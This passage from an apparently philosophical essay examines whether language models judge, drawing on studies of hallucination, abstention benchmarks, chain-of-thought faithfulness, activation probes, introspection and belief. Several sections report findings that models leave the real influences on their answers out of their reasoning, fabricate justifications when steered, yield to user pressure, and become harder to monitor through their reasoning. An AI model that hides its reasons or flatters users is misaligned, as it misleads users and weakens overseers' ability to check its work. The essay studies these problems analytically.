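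However, a model's decision to answer or stay silent does not always reflect its credence. Pettit points out that people sometimes hold on to a judgement for practical reasons, as when they take precautions, hope or trust someone. A climber may treat every rope as if it were worn, although she thinks most are sound. Similarly, a developer may have trained a model to avoid firm answers about medicine however strong the evidence is. If the model's silence does not depend on the penalty or the evidence, it is probably following such a policy.

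### Why training can reward guessing

Models often answer when they should not. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A false but plausible statement like this is called a *hallucination*.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes false answers partly to the first stage of training. A person's name does not reveal his birthday, so a network cannot work out the dates it hasn't learned. The paper shows mathematically that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a network that has been through only this stage should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. But this does not explain why later training fails to teach models to say that they don't know.

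Kalai and colleagues point out that developers usually score models in a way that rewards guessing. Suppose that two models can correctly answer 70 out of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 30, while the second guesses and gets 3 of them right. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so the guesser wins by 73 points to 70. If a wrong answer lost a point, the guesser would score only 46 (73 − 27), and the first model would still score 70. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

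They recommend that each test's instructions state how confident a model must be before it answers, along with the penalty for wrong answers that makes this threshold the best policy. For a threshold of *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), which is the earlier rule solved for the penalty. Stating the threshold is fairer, because how cautious a model should be depends on the penalty. It also makes the test more useful for studying judgement, since the tester can change the threshold while keeping the question the same.

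Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that hallucinations are unavoidable because a model always has to produce something. Kalai and colleagues disagree. They describe a simple system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it doesn't assess any evidence either, which shows that a system could withhold answers perfectly without making judgements.

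### Recognising that a question has no good answer

A model also needs to notice when the problem lies in the question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for something other than a direct answer. In one, a user asks how much of a drug to give her dog, which a vet has prescribed at 5 milligrams per kilogram, but does not give the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false assumption, depend on personal opinion, or concern something nobody knows. The researchers also took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted information needed to solve them. A model could pass by saying it did not know, asking for the missing details, or pointing out what was wrong with the question.

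Models withheld answers almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but hardly at all on a set of medical questions. Larger models in the same family did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length reduced the rate at which they withheld answers by 24 per cent on average. While reasoning, some of these models wrote that information was missing, then made up that information and gave a definite answer.

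These scores don't show the limits of current models, because they come from models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which developers have long since replaced. The effect of training may persist in newer models. Kirichenko and colleagues examined one family, Tülu 3, after each stage of its later training. The final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, made the models worse at withholding judgement. We would expect this from Kalai and colleagues' account if the rewards gave no credit for a sensible refusal to answer.

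Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that models have a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty", but their own evidence leaves room for doubt. Models withheld answers more often when given a carefully written general instruction, and some of their reasoning identified what was missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models registered internally whether a problem was solvable but did not report this in their answers. Like the models that corrected a user's beliefs, these models may have been able to do what the test required but done something else. That ability would do little to show that they judged, because an assessment that has no effect on an answer does not make the answer a judgement.

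The test also combines abilities that have little to do with one another. For example, it treats a question as unanswerable if the answer has changed since the model's training ended. A model can't detect this from the question alone, though it may have learned that such facts often change, and with web access it could look up the answer. Some of the questions are moral dilemmas, and a person who takes a definite view of a dilemma may still have weighed the considerations. Another model classified whether each response withheld an answer. Its classifications matched those of human readers 88 per cent of the time, so small differences between the tested models may not mean much.

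A high score would be open to doubt for other reasons. Most of the questions come from public collections, so later models may have seen them in training. A model could also learn to ask for more information whenever a word problem lacks numbers, or fill its answers with caveats. To guard against indiscriminate caveats, Kirichenko and colleagues included questions that models *should* answer, and found that models seldom withheld an answer without good reason. Passing would show that a model could recognise certain kinds of gap, but not that it could tell when the evidence present is too weak, which is a more common problem for a judge.

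### Changing the evidence and the stakes together

A tester can deal with many of these problems by varying both the strength of the evidence and how serious a mistake would be in the same experiment. Suppose the tester asks a model whether a bridge in an invented town is closed, and that it is initially as likely to be closed as open. Two witnesses say that it is closed, and each is right about such things four times in five, whether the bridge is open or closed. Each report is therefore four times as likely if the bridge is closed as if it is open. If the reports are independent, the model's credence that the bridge is closed should be 0.94, as it was for two matching views of the apes' rewards. If the second witness only repeated what the first had told her, it should be 0.80.

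| What the model learns about the second witness | Credence that the bridge is closed | A mistake costs 1 point | A mistake costs 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| She saw the bridge herself | 0.94 | Answer | Answer |
| She saw the bridge herself, and was wearing a red coat | 0.94 | Answer | Answer |
| She only repeated what the first witness told her | 0.80 | Answer | Withhold |

The model should withhold its answer in only one of the six cases. A model that withheld whenever the penalty was high would also do so when both witnesses had seen the bridge. One that withheld whenever the prompt included an extra detail would do so when the red coat was mentioned. The model's written explanation does not affect its score, so sounding careful does not earn it a higher one.

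As in the chimpanzee experiments with the stone and the leaf, the tester compares the effect of a defeater with that of a similar piece of information that should make no difference. She can use far more kinds of defeater with a model than with a chimpanzee. The two witnesses could become two newspapers that printed the same agency report, or two thermometers connected to one sensor. She should leave the numbers out of some versions, because a model that can do the arithmetic with given odds may not be able to tell how strong a clue is without them. She should also run each version many times and in different words, since the model might withhold judgement once by chance.

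A model that did well across many unfamiliar versions would be distinguishing strong evidence from weak and adjusting its answers to the stakes. A program written only for the version with two witnesses and a bridge could not do the same in the version with thermometers. But the test would not show whether the model withheld its answer *because* it had recognised that the second report was worthless, even if the model had just written that it was.

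## Testing whether a model's assessment produces its conclusion

If a model in the bridge test writes that the second witness only repeated the first, and then withholds its answer, its comment and its decision could still have separate causes. The model might have learned to comment on witnesses in this way and, separately, to withhold its answer whenever a prompt mentions hearsay. Its assessment would then have played no part in its conclusion, so the model would not have judged by it.

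Researchers have several ways to test whether a model's assessment produces its conclusion. They add something to the prompt that sways the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They alter the reasoning, or cut it short, and see whether the answer changes. They also read or change the network's activations while the model works.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In the hint test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say C. She then asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, which is wrong. If the model now answers B, the hint has probably changed its answer, and she checks whether the chain of thought reports this. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a chain of thought reports what produced the answer. The *faithfulness rate* measures one part of this, namely how often the chain of thought reports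 the hint's influence when a hint has changed the answer.

If hints change 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning describes the hint's influence in 10 of those, the rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent. The 60 unchanged answers don't count. If hints rarely change a model's answers, a low rate may therefore be based on only a few cases.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not simply being brief. When reinforcement learning led models to use hints more, they still mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

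Young ran a similar test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little connection to model size. It also varied with the stated source of the hinted answer. The rate was 79.4 per cent for answers attributed to unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9 per cent for those attributed to a professor, and 35.5 per cent for those attributed to the model itself in an earlier conversation.

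These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8 per cent in Young's. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) report 59 per cent for R1 and 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. Young thinks that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that he counted more things as an acknowledgement.

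Even within his study, two ways of classifying the same responses gave very different rates for the professor's hint. A method that began by searching for phrases such as "professor believes" gave 97.3 per cent. Using another model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint gave the 53.9 per cent. A response can mention the professor without presenting his opinion as the reason for the answer. The rates are more useful for comparing models or hints within one study than for measuring how far a given model's reasoning can be trusted.

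Users who see only the final answer learn even less. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. A network does too many things at once for a short piece of prose to list them all. They sampled many responses to each question and measured how often at least one of 16 mentioned the hint. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, this happened nearly 90 per cent of the time with the professor's hint.

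That is weaker support than it sounds, because a model that mentions the hint in at least one of 16 responses might still leave it out of most of them. If each response has a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 0.89. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was hidden data about the question or black squares marking an option.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument, which matters more for judgement, is that a hint can affect an answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look for considerations in favour of B, which might then lead it to answer B. To separate this from a direct effect, a researcher can take the reasoning the model wrote with the hint and put it after the original question without the hint. If the model still answers B, the hint is affecting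 the answer through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava used a method that separates the two routes and found that part of a hint's effect could come through reasoning that never mentioned it.

A juror who admires the prosecutor may notice only the evidence of guilt and convict because of that evidence. She is biased, perhaps without knowing it, but her assessment produced her verdict. If her admiration had settled the verdict directly, and she had then written down some evidence to go with it, her assessment would have played no part in the verdict. The faithfulness rate does not distinguish between these two cases.

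*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models' reasoning can also be unfaithful on ordinary prompts without planted hints.

### Altering the reasoning or cutting it short

A more direct test interferes with the reasoning itself. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly in several steps. They changed one step, for example by turning a 2 into a 7, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. If the model then reached a wrong answer, they counted the error as having carried through.

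With Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, this happened in 3.9 per cent of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3 per cent on general knowledge questions and 40.9 per cent on hard reasoning problems. The model's ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent, so it relied more on what it had written on questions it found harder. The researchers had changed numbers in the school problems and wording in the others, which could have explained the difference. But when they changed numbers in hard arithmetic problems, the error carried through 64.5 per cent of the time.

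On the easy problems, the model usually ignored the altered step. It did not need that step, so a person reading the reasoning would have learned little about how it got the answer.

However, whether a model carries an error through or ignores it does not show how good its judgement is. If someone wrote "there are two rivers" in the lost driver's notes, she ought to notice the mistake and stick to her conclusion. Jia and Mu found cases in which the model pointed out the error and corrected it. It is hard to say how many, because human readers often thought the model had silently ignored an error that the automatic classification recorded as corrected.

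A test of judgement should replace one assessment with another that the evidence also allows. Suppose a model is deciding whether a bridge is closed. A witness saw the bridge at dusk from 200 metres away, and the model writes that this was a fair view. The tester changes "fair" to "poor", lets the model continue, and checks whether it becomes less confident that the bridge is closed. For comparison, she changes a remark about the witness's coat. If the conclusion shifts after the first change but not the second, the assessment is probably helping to produce the conclusion.

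Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, interrupted three models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They considered only cases in which reasoning had made the model much more confident than it was without reasoning. In most of these, the model went from having no firm answer to having its final one in a single sentence, a point they call the *commitment boundary*. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent.

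The sentences after the boundary often included phrases that sound like second thoughts, but these sentences had almost no effect on the answer. When the researchers randomly changed a fifth of the numbers in the reasoning up to the boundary, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the steps after the boundary have little or no influence, which may be too strong. When they changed half the numbers after the boundary, the model gave a different answer in 28 per cent of runs. They also located the boundary in hindsight, so a check that had overturned an answer would probably have moved the boundary to a later sentence. An accountant who adds up a column again and gets the same total may still have been checking. To find out whether the model's rechecking is real, a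 researcher would have to put an error before the boundary and see whether the later sentences correct it.

The reasoning before the boundary seems to help produce the answer. Models often held one answer for a while before switching to another, and gpt-oss-20b tended to go through the same temporary answers when it repeated a mathematics problem. In theory, written steps should also matter on some problems because a network can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next fragment of text. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) argues that erasing the chain does no harm when one pass through the network is enough for the task, but that some tasks need sequential work that a single pass cannot replace.

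### Answers that come before the reasoning

If a probe can predict a model's answer before the model has written any reasoning, the reasoning may be a justification for a conclusion the model has already reached. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on questions with two possible answers. They read the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning began. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

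The score was above 0.9 on most tasks, and for spotting anachronisms it was at least 0.988 for every model. For logical deduction it was only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on this task, raising the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent, while that model's accuracy with anachronisms barely changed.

When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite answer, the models often switched, and some of them invented facts to support the new answer. Asked whether a sentence about sport was plausible, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the model stated only true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues found much the same in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), when models decided whether to use an outside tool. A probe could sometimes detect the decision before the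 first word of reasoning. Pushing the activations reversed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the models often defended the new decision in their reasoning.

These experiments show how easily a model can produce reasons for a conclusion that someone else has imposed, but they are weaker evidence that the answer was settled in advance. Cox and colleagues applied their push while the model was writing its reasoning, so they may have changed the reasoning rather than overruled it. They also found that substituting misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers about anachronisms, even though a probe could predict the original answers almost perfectly beforehand. A juror's strong first impression may likewise predict her verdict in most trials, yet she can still change her mind when she hears a good argument.

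A probe may also pick up what a model is about to write rather than what it has decided. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave models puzzles with several candidate answers and probed them just before they first mentioned a wrong candidate. A probe for the next candidate the model would name was right 96.6 per cent of the time. A probe for its final answer was right 22.1 per cent of the time, compared with 18.6 per cent for guessing, and did well only when the model was about to write that answer. With a different model and different questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate, and the researchers could not establish why. Their warning applies less to Cox and colleagues' probes, because the models there were about to begin their reasoning, not give an answer.

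In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, throughout their reasoning. At each stage, they used a probe to predict the final answer, interrupted the model to make it answer, and asked another model whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

On questions that mostly required remembering a fact, the probe and the interruption usually revealed the answer near the start, long before the text did. Asked what people meant by "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options three times, though the probe gave the answer over 90 per cent confidence throughout. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in how the probe's and the text-reader's accuracy grew was 0.417 on the easier questions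 and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227.

In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was about 90 per cent confident of an answer to a question about the programming language Python, but the answer was right for an old version. The model then wrote that the question concerned Python 3, noted the difference, and changed its answer, much as a person might revise a judgement after remembering a relevant fact. The probe's reading changed at about the same point.

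Changes of direction in the text, such as "wait, that's wrong", were about twice as common per step when the probe had not been confident from the start. This suggests they often, but not always, reflect real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues did not find that either the text or the internal state consistently changed first, so a change of direction in the text might describe a revision that has already happened or help cause one.

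A model that reaches its answer early may still have weighed the evidence, because a network processes the whole prompt before it begins to answer. People can also assess evidence without writing anything down. The account that the model then writes of its assessment may be accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant.

### What a model can report about its own states

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such silent steps inside Claude. They developed a way to identify the representations that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so, and called these the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, trace the idea to a theory of the brain in which information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes at once.

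When "France" is in the J-space, the model can use it to find the capital, the currency or the continent. Anthropic, which developed Claude and did the research, reports that when the J-space was blocked, the model still conversed fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". The J-space therefore seems to hold intermediate reasoning steps that never appear in the text.

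Researchers could use this in the bridge test by looking for a representation such as "copied" or "unreliable" when the model reads about the second witness, before it writes anything. They could then remove that representation and see whether the model becomes as confident as it is with two independent witnesses. If it did, and if removing an unrelated representation made no difference, this would be better evidence that the model had judged than anything it wrote. But the "unreliable" representation could still be an association with the word "repeated", so they would also need to run the test with the thermometers and newspapers.

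Whether a model can tell what is going on inside it is a separate question. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added a representation of a known concept, such as writing in capital letters, to a model's activations, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Because he knew what he had added, he could check the answer, which is impossible when a model simply talks about itself. The models sometimes noticed and named the concept, but even the strongest did so in only about 20 per cent of trials.

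In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own answer and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally replied that the word was a mistake. But if he also added the representation of bread to the activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as its own and could give a reason for having said it. So the model's reply apparently depended on its earlier activations and not only on the text, but tampering with those activations could make the reply wrong.

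Later work has partly confirmed these results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) found that models detected a fair share of the added concepts and never reported one when there was none. The ability came from the later training that turns a network into an assistant, and adjustments to the network could improve detection by about 50 to 75 per cent. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that the large open models it tested could often tell that something was odd but not what it was, and then tended to name a common, concrete thing. A model with only this ability might sense that something had influenced its answer and still give the wrong explanation.

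### How well people know their own reasons

People do something similar. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the experimenters suggested it. In other experiments, people's explanations of their own behaviour often matched the guesses of people who had only heard the situation described. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves by applying general ideas about what causes what, rather than by looking inwards.

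In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used a conjuror's trick to swap in the other one. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing features that only the rejected face had. One participant mentioned liking earrings, but the woman originally chosen wore none.

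This *choice blindness* also affects opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly reversed some statements in a survey on moral questions after people had filled it in. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

It would therefore be unfair to conclude that a model doesn't judge because its reasoning leaves out a hint or because it can defend an answer that someone planted. By that standard, the shoppers and the people in the survey don't judge either. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* asks why anyone should have expected a model's reasoning to mention everything that affects its answer.

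But the human experiments mostly test how well people *report* what influenced them, and do not show that people's assessments never affect their conclusions. A juror who learns that one witness copied another usually becomes less sure, even if she could not list everything else that influenced her. The same standard is fair for a machine. Its reasoning need not mention every influence, but its conclusion should often change when its assessment does. On the evidence so far, models come closest to meeting this standard on problems that are hard for them.

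The comparison with the shoppers is not exact, because they explained their choices afterwards, while a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggests treating the text as a scratchpad rather than a story about how the model thinks. Someone doing long division on paper needs the figures she has written down to finish, even though they don't describe her mental processes.

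People who supervise a model by reading its reasoning also want that reasoning to be complete. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor. That matters for safety, but a model that leaves reasons out of its written reasoning may still have judged by them, just as a person may judge by reasons she hides.

### Revising a conclusion and giving way

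If a model drops a conclusion as soon as someone shows disapproval, it probably didn't reach that conclusion by weighing evidence, or at least the evidence no longer influences it much. But good judges also change their minds, so a tester has to distinguish revising for a reason from giving in to pressure.

A user's disagreement can itself be a reason for a model to lower its confidence in an answer. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.90 in its answer, which is odds of 9 to 1, and a user says the answer is wrong. If this user objects to half of all right answers and three quarters of all wrong ones, the objection is 1.5 times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right. The odds fall to 6 to 1, a credence of 0.86, and the model should normally keep its answer. If the user repeats the objection without adding anything, the odds should hardly change, because the repetition provides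 little new evidence. But if she says the model dropped a minus sign in the third line, the model can check that line, which may settle whether the answer is right.

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on their answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models gave way in 58 per cent of cases, changing to a right answer in about 44 per cent of all cases and to a wrong one in about 15 per cent. A model that accepts a correction may not have recognised that the correction was right. It may be agreeing with whatever the user says, in which case its answers will be only as reliable as the user's.

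Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models with an ideal Bayesian in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*. A model answered a question, received another model's advice and the adviser's accuracy, and answered again. It was less likely to change its first answer when it could see that answer than when the answer was hidden, even with the same evidence. It also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted its answer than to advice that supported it. The same model could therefore change its answer too rarely or too readily, depending on what it was shown. People also tend to stick to their earlier answers, but a tester can hide a model's earlier answer from it, which she cannot do with a person who remembers giving it.

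Han and colleagues cite work by Li and others (2026) in which models changed their answers under hostile questioning while their reasoning stayed the same. If the reasoning still supports the old answer, that assessment did not produce the new one.

A tester can check whether a model revises its answers for reasons or gives in to pressure by challenging a mixture of right and wrong answers in the same confident tone. Some challenges give a sound reason, some an irrelevant one and some none. A model that revises for reasons should change its wrong answers mainly when the reason is sound, and should keep most of its right answers whatever the tester says. A model that gives in will respond to the tone and change its answers about as often in every case. The tester can also offer a bad reason that resembles a good one, such as claiming that the model dropped a minus sign when it did not.

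Conclusions can also shift over a long conversation without anyone challenging them. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its stated beliefs on political issues after reading texts from the opposing side. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since a person might also change her mind after reading the other side's best arguments.

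Models can also fail in the opposite way, by holding on to an early guess. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39 per cent lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models often made assumptions in the early turns, attempted a full answer too soon, and kept relying on it after later information showed it was wrong.

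When a model's conclusion has changed over many turns, a tester can copy the evidence and arguments from the conversation into a new one, leaving out the small talk, the compliments and the model's own earlier answers. If the model reaches its new conclusion again, the evidence and arguments may well have caused the change. If it returns to its original conclusion, something else in the conversation probably did.

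## What may be said of a machine's beliefs and claims

A sunflower neither believes nor judges, the table-top robot believes without judging, and the lost driver does both. Nothing can judge without having beliefs, but a system may *seem* to judge without having settled beliefs. For example, a model might write a careful comparison of two witnesses' accounts, state that the bridge is closed, and then plan a route across it. People disagree about how to describe such a system.

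### An image classifier, a chat model and an agent

A network that labels photographs of bridges as open or closed may judge in Reiland's semantic sense, but it has no goal that its labels help it pursue, so on Pettit's account it has no beliefs. If engineers put the same network in a car that has to find its way into town, the car as a whole may have beliefs, because the labels now help to steer it.

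Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, use the word "belief" broadly. When a bank's program predicts that an applicant will probably default, they count the prediction as a belief, or at least a belief-like state, because the program is disposed to act on it, for instance by refusing a credit card. This is reasonable for a program that makes the decision, but the same reasoning does not apply to a classifier that only prints labels, because it does not act on them.

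Anyone who grants that the classifier has beliefs should still be careful in saying what those beliefs are about. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) repeats Dennett's warning about thermostats. A thermostat can't distinguish rooms and boilers from other things, so at most it believes that something is too something, not that the room is too hot. Similarly, if the classifier responds only to traffic cones, it has no beliefs about bridges.

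A chat model that answers without first writing any reasoning is best described as having beliefs without judgement. Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac married, where his bride was that day, and where Sally, whose favourite author is Balzac, should go to see the town where he married. The model answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine, each time. Frankish thinks people could predict these answers only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married there. In another trial it answered Paris, so the belief was not perfectly stable.

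Such a model might still form judgements without stating them, but to establish this, someone would have to find its assessment of the evidence inside the network and show that changing that assessment changes the answer.

Suppose a model has a web browser and a file of notes, and someone asks it whether a lorry can get into town by the old bridge. It finds a newspaper report that the bridge is closed, sees that the report is a year old, and checks the council's notices, which list the bridge as open. It writes in its notes that the report is out of date and plans a route across the bridge. Of the three systems, this agent is the best candidate for judgement. It has a goal, its notes guide what it does next, and its view that the report is out of date seems to affect its conclusion.

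However, the agent could run the same search because it was instructed always to consult two sources, in which case it would resemble the robot whose designer added a second scan. A tester could change the date of the newspaper report to this morning and see whether the agent treats the conflict with the council differently. She could also change the agent's note about the newspaper, but not the report, and see whether the route changes.

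Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that a model can write out its reasoning and store notes without committing itself to what it says. It may reason its way to one answer to a dilemma and, after a reset, reason its way to the opposite answer without trying to reconcile the two. Memory would let it retrieve the first answer, but Leighton thinks retrieving a statement is different from treating it as a commitment. On this account, current models have *norm-sensitivity*, meaning they adjust to norms through learned patterns, but lack *norm-responsibility*, the ability to recognise themselves as bound by those norms.

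The agent could lack norm-responsibility and still judge in McGeer and Pettit's sense, which requires beliefs about evidence but not accountability. Testers can also check part of what Leighton describes by putting two incompatible conclusions in the agent's file and seeing whether it goes back to the evidence for each or adopts the more recent one.

### Careful reasoning without settled beliefs

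If a model concludes in one conversation that a bridge is closed and in another that it is open, each conversation may still contain a judgement. A person who had forgotten yesterday's reasoning might also judge differently today. How much the disagreement matters depends on the evidence. If the evidence only slightly favours the bridge being closed, a model might reasonably reach different conclusions in different runs. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.94 that it is closed, a good judge should almost always reach that conclusion, and an even split would suggest that something other than the evidence is affecting the answer.

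A conclusion that has no effect even within its own conversation is a more serious problem. A single lapse would prove little, since people also act against their judgements. But suppose that over many tasks a model's written conclusions about bridges made no difference to the routes it planned. A judgement forms a belief, and nothing in the model would then function as that belief. It would be wrong to call the conclusions judgements, even if the reasoning behind them were excellent.

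People sometimes have attitudes like this too. Dennett used *opinion* for a person's attitude to a sentence they have classified as true, perhaps without understanding it well. Frankish, if asked for a fact about quarks, would say that they have half-integer spin, though he could explain only vaguely what this means. Such an opinion affects little besides what someone says in a quiz.

Frankish contrasts opinions with *superbeliefs*, which are commitments to use a claim as a premise when deciding what to think and do. For example, someone who accepts that she should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that a brand of crackers contains it, will not eat the crackers. By this standard, a model has at most an opinion about the bridge if it plans without using its conclusion, and something closer to a superbelief if its plans change whenever that conclusion does.

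### Whether it matters that language came first

Pettit's humanoids have beliefs and goals before they acquire language and learn to judge, whereas developers train language models on text before training them to carry out tasks.

Frankish grants models millions of beliefs, because he adopts Dennett's permissive view of belief, but he doubts that they have the desires that lead people to speak. People inform and warn one another because they are social creatures who need one another's help. A model has no needs, so it gains nothing by informing anyone. Frankish compares it to a chess computer, which people can predict by assuming that it wants to play chess, without supposing that it enjoys the game.

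On this view, a model's only basic desire is to play what Frankish calls the *chat game*. The player receives text from an unknown source and must give replies that would be cooperative by human standards, which means informative, well supported, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for example by asking for fiction or verse. A model that answers "Berdychiv" when asked where Balzac married believes that he married there, but it gives the answer because it is a good move in the game. It is not asserting anything, and it never advises, warns or apologises.

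Someone might object that people are only playing the chat game too. Frankish answers that people's words are connected with everything else they do, and a desire to chat would not explain all of that. This answer limits his argument, because he was writing about chatbots whose only behaviour was text. The agent planning the lorry's route also searches, keeps notes and might book a ferry, and its behaviour is easier to predict if we assume that it wants the lorry to arrive. Pettit credits the table-top robot with a goal even though it has no needs, which counts against the reply Frankish could make that the agent has no needs either.

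Frankish also compares a model to a penthouse without the lower floors. When people reason in words, they rely on older abilities, shared with other animals, to decide which premises to accept, which goals to pursue and whether to act on the result. He thinks models have the machinery for reasoning in words without these abilities. He recommends that builders of general intelligence start with robots that have needs and social skills, and add explicit reasoning last.

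Frankish may be right that the lower levels are necessary, but it is less clear that they have to come first. A child can recite "seven eights are fifty-six" before she knows what multiplication is, and later learn to use it to work out the cost of eight tickets. Likewise, further training might teach a model to check claims and act on what it finds. If its conclusions then result from its assessment of the evidence, it does not matter that it could write about evidence before it could do any of this.

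The order does affect how strongly a system's words count as evidence that it judges. If one of Pettit's humanoids says that some tracks are too old to show where the deer are, her remark is strong evidence that she judges, because a creature that never assessed evidence would have little reason to make it. But a model may have learned to write such remarks from text. Suppose a model that judges would make the remark 90 per cent of the time, and one that only imitates judges would make it 80 per cent of the time. The remark then multiplies the odds that the model judges by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability rises only from 0.50 to 0.53.

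Models may also have learned from text some facts about assertion that the humanoids would have had to learn from one another. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", whose oddness philosophers call *Moore's paradox*. Overall, the models accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than contradictions, as people do. The models accepted these sentences much more often when the speaker was reading the first part aloud from a worksheet, so they were not responding only to the wording. The increase averaged 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not.

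The researchers then asked what Robin could say if her evidence showed that something was true but she believed it was false. The models answered that she could only deny it. But when the researchers asked who might utter the paradoxical sentence, the models included her. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models named Moore in their written reasoning more than 89 per cent of the time.

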